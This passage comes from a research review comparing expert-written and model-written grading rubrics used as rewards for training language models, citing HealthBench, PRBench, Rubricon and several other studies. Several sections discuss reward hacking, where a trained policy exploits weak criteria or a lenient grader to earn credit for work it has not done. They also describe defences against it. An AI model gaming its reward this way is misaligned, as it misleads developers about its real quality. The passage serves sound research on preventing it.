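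Experts write rubrics slowly, so the case for using them also depends on needing only a few rubrics. Surge trained a model on about 900 prompts, while Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions and Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 prompts in each field. Surge argues that a small amount of very good data can be enough if the tasks are at the edge of what models can do.

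### How professionals write and check criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known collection of expert rubrics. It pairs 5,000 conversations about health with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, or nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, communication and awareness of context. HealthBench scores answers with the same weighted formula that Zhang and colleagues use, and Akyürek and colleagues adopted that formula for PRBench.

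For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The legal contributors hold law degrees, and the finance contributors have a master's degree, a CFA (a professional investment qualification) or at least six years of experience. They based the questions on their own work or on what clients ask them, and wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each. To weight a criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that level's range. Weights of 8 to 10 are for essentials, and weights of 1 to 3 are for useful extras. Akyürek and colleagues expected this two-step choice to make the weights more consistent.

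A second expert then reviewed and edited each rubric, and an automated check looked for criteria that were vague or tested several things at once. Finally, experts who hadn't written the tasks judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they agreed with 93.9% of them. This last review didn't test whether the rubrics were complete, or whether another expert would have chosen similar weights.

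The New Hampshire rubric suggests that such problems can remain. Three of its criteria, worth 8 points each, credit closely related versions of the argument that the officer couldn't expect his words to stay private, although the instructions forbid redundant criteria. The rubric also classes any mention of pre-trial motions, such as a motion to suppress evidence, as "critically detrimental", a level meant for errors that make an answer invalid. Another lawyer might think suppression worth raising after a warrantless search.

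NVIDIA's ProfBench covers chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. A data vendor hired by NVIDIA recruited 38 experts, who wrote 80 tasks, spent 10 to 20 hours on each, and weren't allowed to use language models. Every task has 15 to 59 criteria, each with a written justification and a weight from 1 to 4. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so knowing a field well evidently doesn't make someone good at writing criteria for it.

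The table gives one criterion from each field, in shortened form.

| Field | Task | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Law (PRBench) | Defend a client charged with wiretapping | Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* |
| Finance (PRBench) | Plan how a bank should respond as its liquidity falls | Uses same-day secured borrowing first, and longer loans only if still needed |
| Chemistry (ProfBench) | Neutralise a mixture of two acids with sodium hydroxide | Finds that the mixture reaches pH 7.0 after 0.11938 litres, give or take 0.001 |
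| Physics (ProfBench) | Calculate a ratio in a model of hypothetical particles called axions | Adds up five contributions to get 65/4 |
| Finance (ProfBench) | Assess a fund that sells bonds to pay for vaccines | States that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating |
| Consulting (ProfBench) | Plan after-school science classes in Hong Kong | Calculates the processing fee as 5% of net tuition plus HK$5 per paid seat |

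These criteria require very different amounts of expertise. A practitioner would know the order in which a bank should borrow. The chemistry and physics criteria are closer to an answer key, which anyone who can solve the problem could write. The consulting criterion repeats a formula from the prompt, so a model could have written it without any expertise in consulting.

In results published in 2025, GPT-5 scored 67.2% on HealthBench and led ProfBench with 65.9%. The best scores on PRBench were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, falling to 0.39 and 0.37 on the hardest questions. Much stronger models have appeared since.

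### How often experts and graders agree

Even a perfect rubric gives a poor reward if the grader misapplies it. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade answers to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two experts had a kappa of 0.589. If about half the criteria were met, they would have given the same verdict roughly 80% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini, which became the benchmark's grader, averaged 0.603 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.535.

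On macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met and unmet criteria, o4-mini scored 0.801 and the experts scored 0.813. Akyürek and colleagues report that both scores are higher than the corresponding HealthBench scores. By this measure, physicians agreed with one another and with the grader less often than the lawyers and finance professionals did.

In ProfBench, Wang and colleagues found much better agreement between experts. When two more annotators from the same field repeated 1,127 verdicts, the multi-rater kappa was 0.912. Yet the best model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of only 79.2 out of 100. Because experts applied the criteria so consistently, the grader's disagreements with them look mostly like grader error, whereas in PRBench such disagreements could reflect ambiguous criteria just as much.

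Of the four ProfBench fields, GPT-5 scored lowest in physics, at 49.3%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro graded physics answers best, with a macro-F1 of 87.3. Physics is probably easier to grade because the criteria contain the intermediate results, so the grader only needs to find the right numbers in the answer.

### Writing criteria that can withstand training

A badly worded criterion makes a model's score slightly wrong on a benchmark, but in training the policy can learn to exploit it. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues describe how Surge's experts try to prevent this.

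Rubrics can reward wrong answers if their writers take literally the usual advice that each criterion should test one thing. Suppose someone split the sodium bicarbonate dose into three criteria: the answer gives a dose in mEq, the dose covers the first four hours, and the dose is about 150. An answer recommending 780 mEq over four hours would meet two of the three. Surge instead aims for the smallest meaningful unit, which here would be the whole recommendation. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues call this "maximum viable atomicity".

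The experts also base their rubrics on the user's intent. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, and training on it would teach the policy to ignore context. Before writing any criteria, the expert therefore reads answers from several models and restates in their own words what the user wants and why.

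The expert then tests each criterion with a model grader. The expert grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the expert looks for ambiguous wording in the criterion and revises it. Next, the expert edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the grader's verdict flips too. For the dose criterion, the expert could change 150 mEq to 780. A grader that still gave a yes verdict would be responding to something other than the dose.

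One criterion that failed this process required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader objected to the phrase "his heart". The expert rewrote the criterion to specify the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the grader then judged both versions of the poem correctly. Like Gunjal and colleagues, Surge puts the correct answer inside any factual criterion.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues describe this calibration as a defence against reward hacking. It should catch criteria that are ambiguous from the start, but it covers only the answers the expert thinks to try. It also can't reveal a missing criterion, since it tests only the criteria already in the rubric.

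### Training on about 900 expert rubrics

ComplexConstraints consists of 1,000 training prompts and a separate public benchmark of 75. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19. Business writing makes up 39% of the training prompts and scheduling 22%, and many of the prompts include requirements that are unstated or depend on one another. For each task, one expert drafted the prompt and a reference answer, and a second reviewed the work.

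On the public benchmark, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score, 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Very good answers can still produce scores this low. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass a task with 20 criteria only 36% of the time.

Training uses partial credit instead. The general formula is

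reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

For ComplexConstraints, every criterion was required and α and β were 0, so the reward was the share of criteria met. Surge trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering, on about 900 of the prompts and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5-mini graded the responses.

Surge also trained an agent from a much larger model, GLM 4.6, which is open and has about 355 billion parameters. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records. The agent works in customer support and has 23 tools for actions such as searching orders and processing returns. For each task, experts wrote criteria such as noticing that a power supply is too weak for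 the customer's graphics card. The model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and its reward was again the share of criteria met.

The table shows the results. In every row, the baseline is the same model before this training.

| Policy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ComplexConstraints, held-out prompts (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | AdvancedIF (instruction following) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
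| Qwen3-4B | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | CoreCraft, 150 held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| GLM 4.6 | BFCL Parallel (calling several functions at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| GLM 4.6 | τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Both models improved on tests from outside their training data, which is better evidence than the gains on held-out prompts. Qwen3-4B was trained only on single prompts, yet its largest gain on MultiChallenge was in following instructions from earlier in a conversation, where its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that tracking 19 requirements in one prompt is the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over several turns.

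They also compare the trained 4B model with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which is about 60 times larger and met 73.9% of the criteria on the held-out prompts without this training. They say the expert-written examples closed the gap between the two models, but this is true only for this kind of task. The comparison also uses a version of the larger model that doesn't reason before answering.

In CoreCraft, the trained model's 36.8% on held-out tasks is not directly comparable with the best published score on the benchmark, 30.8% from Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The held-out set seems to be easier, since GLM 4.6 scored 25.4% on it before training, while its successor GLM-5 scored only 17.4% on the benchmark.

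These experiments show that training on expert rubrics works, but they don't establish that expert authorship is the reason. Neither study trained the same model on the same prompts using model-written rubrics or a holistic judge. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues also credit CoreCraft's varied tasks and realistic workflows, but didn't vary these separately from the rubrics. The ComplexConstraints results come from a single training run. Surge's researchers checked for reward hacking by reading a sample of answers from before and after training. They found no systematic decline in quality, but give no figures.

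The experiments also don't test the part of the argument that says experts know how much each requirement matters, because both studies weighted every criterion equally. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues say that the optimiser learns which aspects of a task need improvement, but GRPO, which they used for CoreCraft, gives the optimiser only one number per answer. The CoreCraft grader also received only the agent's final response, so a lucky guess could earn the same reward as a careful search.

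### Which AdvancedIF rubrics did people write?

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues describe AdvancedIF as independent of their own work, with different people writing the rubrics. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the Meta study that introduced the benchmark, states in a footnote that Surge was the vendor. So Surge supplied the experts for both the training data and one of the two outside tests of the 4B model. The individual writers may well have been different, but if the company has a characteristic way of writing prompts and criteria, learning it in training would also raise the model's score on AdvancedIF. MultiChallenge is therefore probably the better test of transfer.

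People wrote every prompt and rubric in AdvancedIF, a benchmark by He and colleagues with 1,645 conversations and up to 20 criteria for each. The person who wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric, which then went through several rounds of review. The benchmark includes only prompts on which a model's answer had failed to follow some instruction. As in ComplexConstraints, an answer has to meet every criterion to pass. GPT-5 had the best score in the late 2025 results, at 77.9%.

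In Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), He and colleagues used a small set of expert-written rubrics to train a model that wrote the training rubrics for a much larger number of prompts. They also trained the grader on verdicts from human annotators and added criteria to discourage reward hacking. According to Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, this grader's F1 score against human verdicts was 0.728, compared with 0.515 for an ordinary prompted model. RIFL raised the AdvancedIF score of Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, by 6.7 points.

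Surge's 4B model gained 8.4 points on the same benchmark, and Mehta, Panavas and colleagues present this as a sign that expert rubrics are more efficient than synthetic ones. They acknowledge that the comparison is "suggestive rather than controlled", because the models and training methods differed. A model that starts at 28.2% also has a lot of room to improve, and RIFL isn't a clear example of training without experts, since both its rubric generator and its grader learned from human work. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues also cite RubricBench, a benchmark on which human-written rubrics led to more accurate judgements than model-written ones.

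RIFL suggests that experts could instead write examples and check verdicts while models produce most of the rubrics. The grader improved because of human verdicts, which are much quicker to produce than rubrics.

### One rubric from a hundred expert judgements

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used even less expert time. They work at Vanguard, an investment company that doesn't sell training data. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions as search queries. A fixed search system then retrieves passages, and another fixed model uses them to answer the question.

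The experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained what made some better than others. Bansal and colleagues condensed the explanations into a single rubric for all prompts. It has four criteria: keeping the question's intent (weight 0.35), keeping important names and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean, searchable query (0.15). A grader rates each from 0 to 2. The reward combines the rubric score with an automatic score for how well the query retrieves passages containing the answer, and the rubric score makes up 15%, 30% or 45% of the total.

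Bansal and colleagues wanted a "dense" reward, meaning one with many possible values, because GRPO learns nothing when every answer in a group ties. If a binary reward has probability p of being 1, a group of G answers ties with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If eight answers each have a 10% chance of success, a binary reward gives them all the same score 43% of the time. In practice, ties were much more common, and only 6.5% of groups had any variation in reward. A graded retrieval score raised this share to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%, so the rubric contributed very little of the increase.

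The rubric did contribute to the results. Without any rewriting, the search system placed a passage with the answer in its top three for 71.9% of questions. Training on the graded retrieval score alone did not change this figure, and adding the rubric raised it to between 73.6% and 74.0%. Bansal and colleagues emphasise a larger gain of about six points over training with a binary reward, but that training had made the search worse than no rewriting. The comparison is also not quite fair, because they replaced tied groups when training with the dense rewards but not when training with the binary one.

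Since the policy could have learned to exploit the rubric's grader, Bansal and colleagues had two other models rate the final answers from 1 to 10 without the rubric. These models saw the question, the known answer and the new answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding the rubric raised the average rating from 0.743 to about 0.755 when the search used three passages, and from 0.753 to as much as 0.762 with ten. Both models rated the rubric-trained versions higher at all three rubric weights. The improvement is small, but it's unlikely to come from exploiting the rubric's grader. Bansal and colleagues didn't report these ratings for answers based on the original questions, so it's unclear how much the whole procedure improved the answers.

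The study provides less evidence about expertise than its title suggests. Bansal and colleagues designed the method with financial documents in mind but tested it on Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge questions people had typed into Google. They didn't try a rubric written by a model, and a model asked what makes a good search query could plausibly have produced the same four criteria.

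## The case for rubrics written by models

A company can pay experts to write a thousand rubrics, as Surge did, but many developers train on far more prompts than that. *RubricHub* (2026) has about 110,000 questions, each with a rubric written by language models. Experts would have needed about 550 years of full-time work to write that many rubrics at 10 hours each, the least that ProfBench's experts spent on a task, and about 55 years even at one hour each.

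*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that every new prompt adds the cost of another expert-written rubric. Once a model can write good rubrics, each additional one costs very little.

Advocates claim that a model can write useful criteria if it has evidence of what separates good answers from bad ones and its drafts are tested before training. RLCF's candidate-based checklists, which a model wrote after reading flawed answers, were an early example. Later methods take their evidence from other models' answers, human choices between answers, or existing expert writing. Most come from universities and from model developers such as Meta and Tencent, which would save money if models could replace expert writers.

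### Why a bare prompt gives shallow criteria

The simplest method is to show a model the prompt and ask for a rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested this on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a difficult question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% when it first wrote a rubric from the prompt and then graded both answers against it. Llama 3.1-405B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.5%.

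A model that hasn't seen any answers has no information about where answers to this prompt go wrong, so it tends to list requirements that nearly every answer meets. The two answers then tie, which probably explains part of why accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The instructions also forbade criteria that answer the question directly, although the answers in a JudgeBench pair usually differ in whether they are correct. A criterion could therefore require sound reasoning, but the grader still had to decide whether the reasoning was sound.

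Rubrics written by models can still be useful as rewards. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, even rubrics written without reference answers gave better results than a holistic judge.

When Shen and colleagues showed the rubric writer some sample answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 66.8%. But on a second test, made up of people's choices between chatbot answers, it scored 64.7% with these rubrics and 67.1% without any. Llama did slightly worse with the rubrics on both tests. Sample answers therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the models did better with rubrics than without them in only one of the four comparisons.

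### Splitting broad criteria and removing bad ones

Developers can also use several models to write criteria, since one may produce criteria that another misses. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricHub's method as combining criteria from several models and then comparing high-quality answers. The comparison should produce criteria that distinguish between strong answers. The resulting rubrics average more than 30 criteria in medicine and writing, whereas the medical rubrics by Gunjal and colleagues averaged 7.5. Medicine and science each make up 27.1% of RubricHub, and most of the rest is instruction following and writing.

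The rubrics clearly separate models of different sizes, and the scores leave room for improvement. This is a reasonable check, but rubrics that just rewarded longer and more thorough answers might also pass it.

Shen and colleagues split criteria that are too broad, a method they call recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). GPT-4o reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four of its own and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts a rubric. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, GPT-4o writes two narrower ones to replace or supplement it. In one example, a man sues his former roommate for malicious prosecution, and the question is whether he can use evidence of the roommate's reputation for dishonesty. A draft criterion required the answer to consider the legal elements of malicious prosecution correctly. The refined version lists the elements, so a grader can check for them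 without having studied law: someone started criminal proceedings, they ended in the plaintiff's favour, there was no probable cause, and there was malice.

Each new criterion must then pass two filters. One rejects criteria that favour answers from a weak model, Llama 3-8B, over answers from GPT-4o. The other uses a language model to reject criteria that largely repeat or contradict existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejections, by which time a rubric on JudgeBench has grown from about seven criteria to about 20.

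The reason for removing overlap is partly mathematical. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer meets more of m equally weighted criteria. If every criterion tends to favour the better answer, Shen and colleagues show that

chance of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

where μ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, σ² is the variance of its noise, and ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two criteria. If μ²/σ² is 0.2, 20 criteria with uncorrelated noise bring this upper limit down to 14%. With a correlation of 0.2, they bring it down to only 66%, and no number of extra criteria can push it below 61%. The formula limits the error rather than predicting it, but it shows why a long list of similar criteria may be little better than a short one.

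RRD therefore also gives overlapping criteria less weight. It computes the weights by multiplying the inverse square root of the criteria's covariance matrix by a vector of ones. If two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent, all with equal variance, the weights are 30%, 30% and 40%. This reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it. Even if the first two criteria were nearly identical, they would together get 59% of the weight, compared with 50% if they were merged into one.

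GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 73.3% with RRD rubrics, compared with 70.0% when all criteria had equal weight. Some of the improvement over judging without a rubric may come from Gemini's knowledge, because the judge without a rubric had no access to Gemini's answers. Accuracy was 62.3% when the only samples were GPT-4o's own answers and 72.4% when they were Gemini's.

Shen and colleagues then trained two small models on 4,000 WildChat prompts. Both tests in the table use rubrics, and HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench.

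| Reward | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | Llama 3.1-8B, BiGGen Bench | Llama 3.1-8B, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Rubrics drafted from sample answers | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| RRD | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD gave the best result in every column. The study also emphasises that the training reward rose by up to 160% with RRD and only 10–20% with other rubrics, but each method's reward was measured with its own rubrics. RRD's splitting produces criteria that the starting model often fails, so the score has more room to rise.

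The splitting can go too far. One user asked for a sales email about website speed, as short as possible and focused on revenue. The first draft of the rubric had seven criteria, including a 100-word limit and a ban on technical detail unrelated to benefits. The final version had 30 criteria. It rewarded an analogy, a metaphor or story, case studies, statistics, an outline of the process and the names of specific technologies. One criterion still mentioned brevity, but the 100-word limit was gone, and no short email could meet all 30 criteria. Every added criterion distinguished some sample answers from others, but many did so by favoring longer emails, which the user didn't want.

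### Rubricon, step by step

Tkachenko and colleagues work at Handshake AI, which supplies AI developers with expert annotators. Their method, Rubricon, also uses differences between stronger and weaker models, but adds a search for what the rubric has missed.

The method starts with five sample answers from a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weaker one, Llama 3.1-8B. GPT-5.1 then writes five separate drafts of the rubric. Its input includes the prompt, its own sample answers, any reference material, and instructions to make each criterion clear, self-contained and limited to one requirement. It labels each criterion critical, major or minor, which carry weights of 5, 3 and 1.

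To choose a draft, a grader checks every sample answer against every criterion three times. A criterion's strong–weak edge is

edge = pass rate of the stronger model's answers − pass rate of the weaker model's answers

The table shows a draft with three criteria for the sodium bicarbonate question, using invented verdicts.

| Criterion | Stronger model | Weaker model | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 3 of 9 (0.33) | 0.47 |
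| Mentions sodium bicarbonate | 15 of 15 (1.00) | 9 of 9 (1.00) | 0.00 |
| States the dose without any qualification | 6 of 15 (0.40) | 5 of 9 (0.56) | −0.16 |

The average edge is 0.10, and Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average. It then adds criteria in four ways:

- **Gap fill** takes criteria from the four rejected drafts if they cover something new. It ignores those that every sample answer meets.
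- **Prompt coverage** breaks the prompt into separate requirements and adds a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't fully cover.
- **Negative probing** has the model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might overlook. A reviewer that sees only the prompt and one such answer lists its faults, and any the rubric doesn't cover become new criteria.
- **Completeness probing** has the model write an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric. A reviewer that can't see the rubric looks for anything important that is still missing.

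Rubricon then removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, such as the third one in the table. It also removes criteria that a language model rates as easy for a weak or evasive answer to meet, which would probably include the second. It repeats the adding and pruning once.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics on ProfBench, PRBench, HealthBench and ACE, a benchmark of everyday consumer tasks. For each task, they collected answers from eight models, ranked them by the generated rubric and by the expert one, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Rubricon averaged 0.428, ahead of the best rival, RRD, at 0.393. Ignoring ties, both methods typically place an answer about 2.5 places from its position in the expert ranking (root mean square), compared with 3.2 for a random order. It's hard to know how much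 room for improvement this leaves without knowing how closely two experts' rubrics would agree.

Choosing the best draft raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.359 for a typical draft to 0.364. Gap fill and prompt coverage didn't improve it. Negative probing raised it to 0.388, completeness probing to 0.395, pruning to 0.408 and the second round to 0.428. Pooling all five drafts gave 0.402, which is higher than RRD's score, but the pooled rubrics averaged 103 criteria, compared with 32 for Rubricon.

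The rubric writer had physicians' answers to work from on HealthBench and experts' step-by-step reasoning on PRBench. RRD had the same material, so the comparison with it is fair, but the scores don't show how well either method would do from the prompts alone.

The expert rubrics were an imperfect standard. Tkachenko and colleagues left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because of problems such as vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on its own rubrics.

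One example from Rubricon shows a possible risk of pruning. A user says that a friend has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is struggling to breathe, and asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". Rubricon removed a criterion against suggesting that the situation is safe to manage at home, and another against advice that could increase the danger. Both look shallow because an evasive answer would meet them, and the correlation with the physicians' rubric rose from 0.420 to 0.925 after pruning. But in GRPO, such criteria would have no effect while every answer met them, and would penalise the policy if it started giving dangerous advice.

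To test the rubrics as rewards, Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and scored it on 500 others with the physicians' rubrics. The model scored 0.739 after training on Rubricon's rubrics and 0.708 after training on RRD's, a difference of 0.0315 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.043). With two other graders, the differences were 0.027 and 0.035, so the advantage doesn't depend on the grader used in training. The interval covers variation between prompts but not between repeated training runs. The starting model scored about 0.61, so training on RRD's rubrics produced roughly three quarters of the gain from training on Rubricon's.

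The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the physicians' rubrics, so it doesn't show whether Rubricon can replace those rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues had the physicians' rubrics for the same prompts and used them in preliminary training runs to choose the settings. They still recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics. This advice serves the commercial interest of a company that supplies experts, but it is also consistent with a rank correlation of 0.428.

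### Testing each criterion on purpose-written answers

The strong–weak edge shows which criteria the stronger model's answers meet more often, but not whether meeting them made those answers better. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Its method starts with an empty rubric and adds or splits criteria for up to ten rounds, keeping a new criterion only if it passes two tests.

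In the first test, a model writes an answer that meets the new criterion and everything already in the rubric. It then edits the answer as little as possible so that it fails only the new criterion. Another call to a model compares the two versions, and the criterion passes the test only if the original is judged better.

This test alone can let useless criteria through. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. Removing the steps may leave only "29", which looks worse than the original because it has no explanation at all. The second test therefore works in reverse. A model writes the best answer it can that doesn't meet the criterion, such as a one-step explanation that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and then edits it to meet the criterion. The criterion passes only if the edited answer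 is better. Here the two answers are equally good, so the criterion fails.

Models identified the better of two rubrics much more reliably by comparing answers written to fit each one than by comparing the rubrics themselves. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked models which version was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the better rubric 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics' text and 91% of the time when it compared the answers.

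They also prove that, under idealised conditions, comparing answers in this way gives the same ranking as training a policy on each rubric. The trained policy must satisfy its rubric completely while otherwise staying as close as possible to the starting policy. It would then produce the starting policy's answers, minus those that fail the rubric. The proof doesn't account for grader error, so it doesn't cover a policy that learns to get credit for criteria it hasn't met.

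Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train three small models on WildChat prompts. The table gives win rates corrected for length on AlpacaEval and for style on Arena-Hard. The strongest competing method, Chasing the Tail, refines rubrics by comparing pairs of strong answers.

| Policy | Test | Before | Rubrics from a bare prompt | Chasing the Tail | Rubrics on Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval | 16.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
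| Qwen2.5-3B | Arena-Hard | 27.6 | 29.5 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 29.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard | 53.4 | 55.2 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 40.2 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 74.8 |

These results are useful because neither benchmark grades by rubric, and ordinary requests like those in AlpacaEval were a weak point for RLCF. Even the bare-prompt rubrics improved every policy. But correcting for length cut the 7B model's gain in AlpacaEval win rate by about half, from 19.3 points to 9.5. The lead over Chasing the Tail was also very small for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval.

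In both tests, a model decides which answer wins, so the finished rubric reflects that model's preferences. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judges the answers in these benchmarks and may well share some of those preferences.

### Training a rubric writer on human choices

Lv and colleagues, mainly at Tencent and Fudan University, used human judgement as evidence without asking anyone to write a rubric. They studied research reports, which are long answers that an agent writes to open-ended questions after searching the web. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of reports. Three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided the label.

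The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to write rubrics. The model earns +1 if its rubric gives the experts' preferred report a higher score than the other one, and −1 if not. The reward also includes a language model's assessment of the rubric and a penalty for incorrect formatting.

On pairs held out from training, the trained writer's rubrics picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time, compared with 58.5% for rubrics from the same model before training and 60.8% for GPT-5's. A fixed general rubric did no better than chance. Lv and colleagues describe 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, as a practical upper limit. But the labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than one expert's choices, so a good rubric writer could in principle exceed that limit.

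The difference was larger when they used the rubrics to train a research agent. On the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench, where language models judge the reports, the agent scored 41.8 without rubric training, 42.9 with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the trained rubric writer's. GPT-5 is a much larger model than the writer, so the writer seems to have learned something from the experts' choices that GPT-5 didn't supply from the prompt.

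This rubric writer's training may not transfer well to other tasks. When Tkachenko and colleagues ran it on their four benchmarks, its average correlation with the expert rubrics was only about 0.25, or 0.30 when it also saw sample answers and any reference material. It is a smaller model than GPT-5.1 and was trained only on research reports.

### Rubrics from papers and expert prose

A model can base its rubrics on work that experts have already published. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes how a model can extract research goals, and a rubric for each, from scientific papers. Qwen3-30B-A3B then learned to write research plans for these goals and graded its own plans against the rubrics. Because a paper describes how its authors approached the problem, the rubric can include considerations that the policy wouldn't generate on its own.

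Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the rubrics. The preference result is more persuasive than a higher rubric score, but the experts compared the trained model only with the original, so another reward might have worked just as well. A paper also describes just one way to pursue a goal. When Tkachenko and colleagues derived criteria from the differences between a model's answer and an expert's, the criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices.

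In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta study, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) use expert writing to correct the preferences of models that write and apply rubrics. They removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer science papers and had models write a replacement of similar length. Model judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the sections were scored with rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, the replacement won every time. These rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that summarised the whole paper scored higher than one whose author had chosen what to leave out.

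This is a problem for any method that relies on a model's judgement of quality. If both the stronger and the weaker model write miniature papers, comparing their outputs won't reveal the fault.

Li and colleagues' method, RL-XAR, assumes that the expert's text is better and searches for criteria that explain why. It improves the general instructions that a model follows when writing rubrics, rather than editing individual rubrics. In each round, another model receives the current instructions, the average difference between the expert and model scores, and the cases where the model's text scored higher. It then revises the instructions to shift the difference in the expert's favour. In a trial with 13 papers, this difference went from −4.2 to +2.8 on papers held out from the optimisation. The new rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the purpose of the section.

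Such a process could produce rubrics that reward any habit that distinguishes people from models, whether or not it improves the writing. The instructions warn against superficial signs, and Li and colleagues also checked whether the rubrics respond to quality. Human writing outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for papers rated well written, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones, which suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a person wrote the text.

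They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to write paper sections. After a first round of training, they generated a second set of rubrics to find the faults that remained. On this second set, the model scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before any training (the human originals count as 10). The first round therefore introduced faults that the starting model didn't have. Training on both sets brought the score back to 10.4. On a third set, used only for evaluation, the final model scored 9.6, up from 8.4 at the start and level with Claude 5.5 Opus.

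The researchers also compared the trained and original models blind, using sections from their own papers, and preferred the trained one by 16 to 2. When the models had to continue a story from a published book, they preferred the trained one by 19 to 1. The margins are large, but the samples are small and the researchers were judging their own method. On Wikipedia articles, the rubric score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the grader used in training was too weak for that task.

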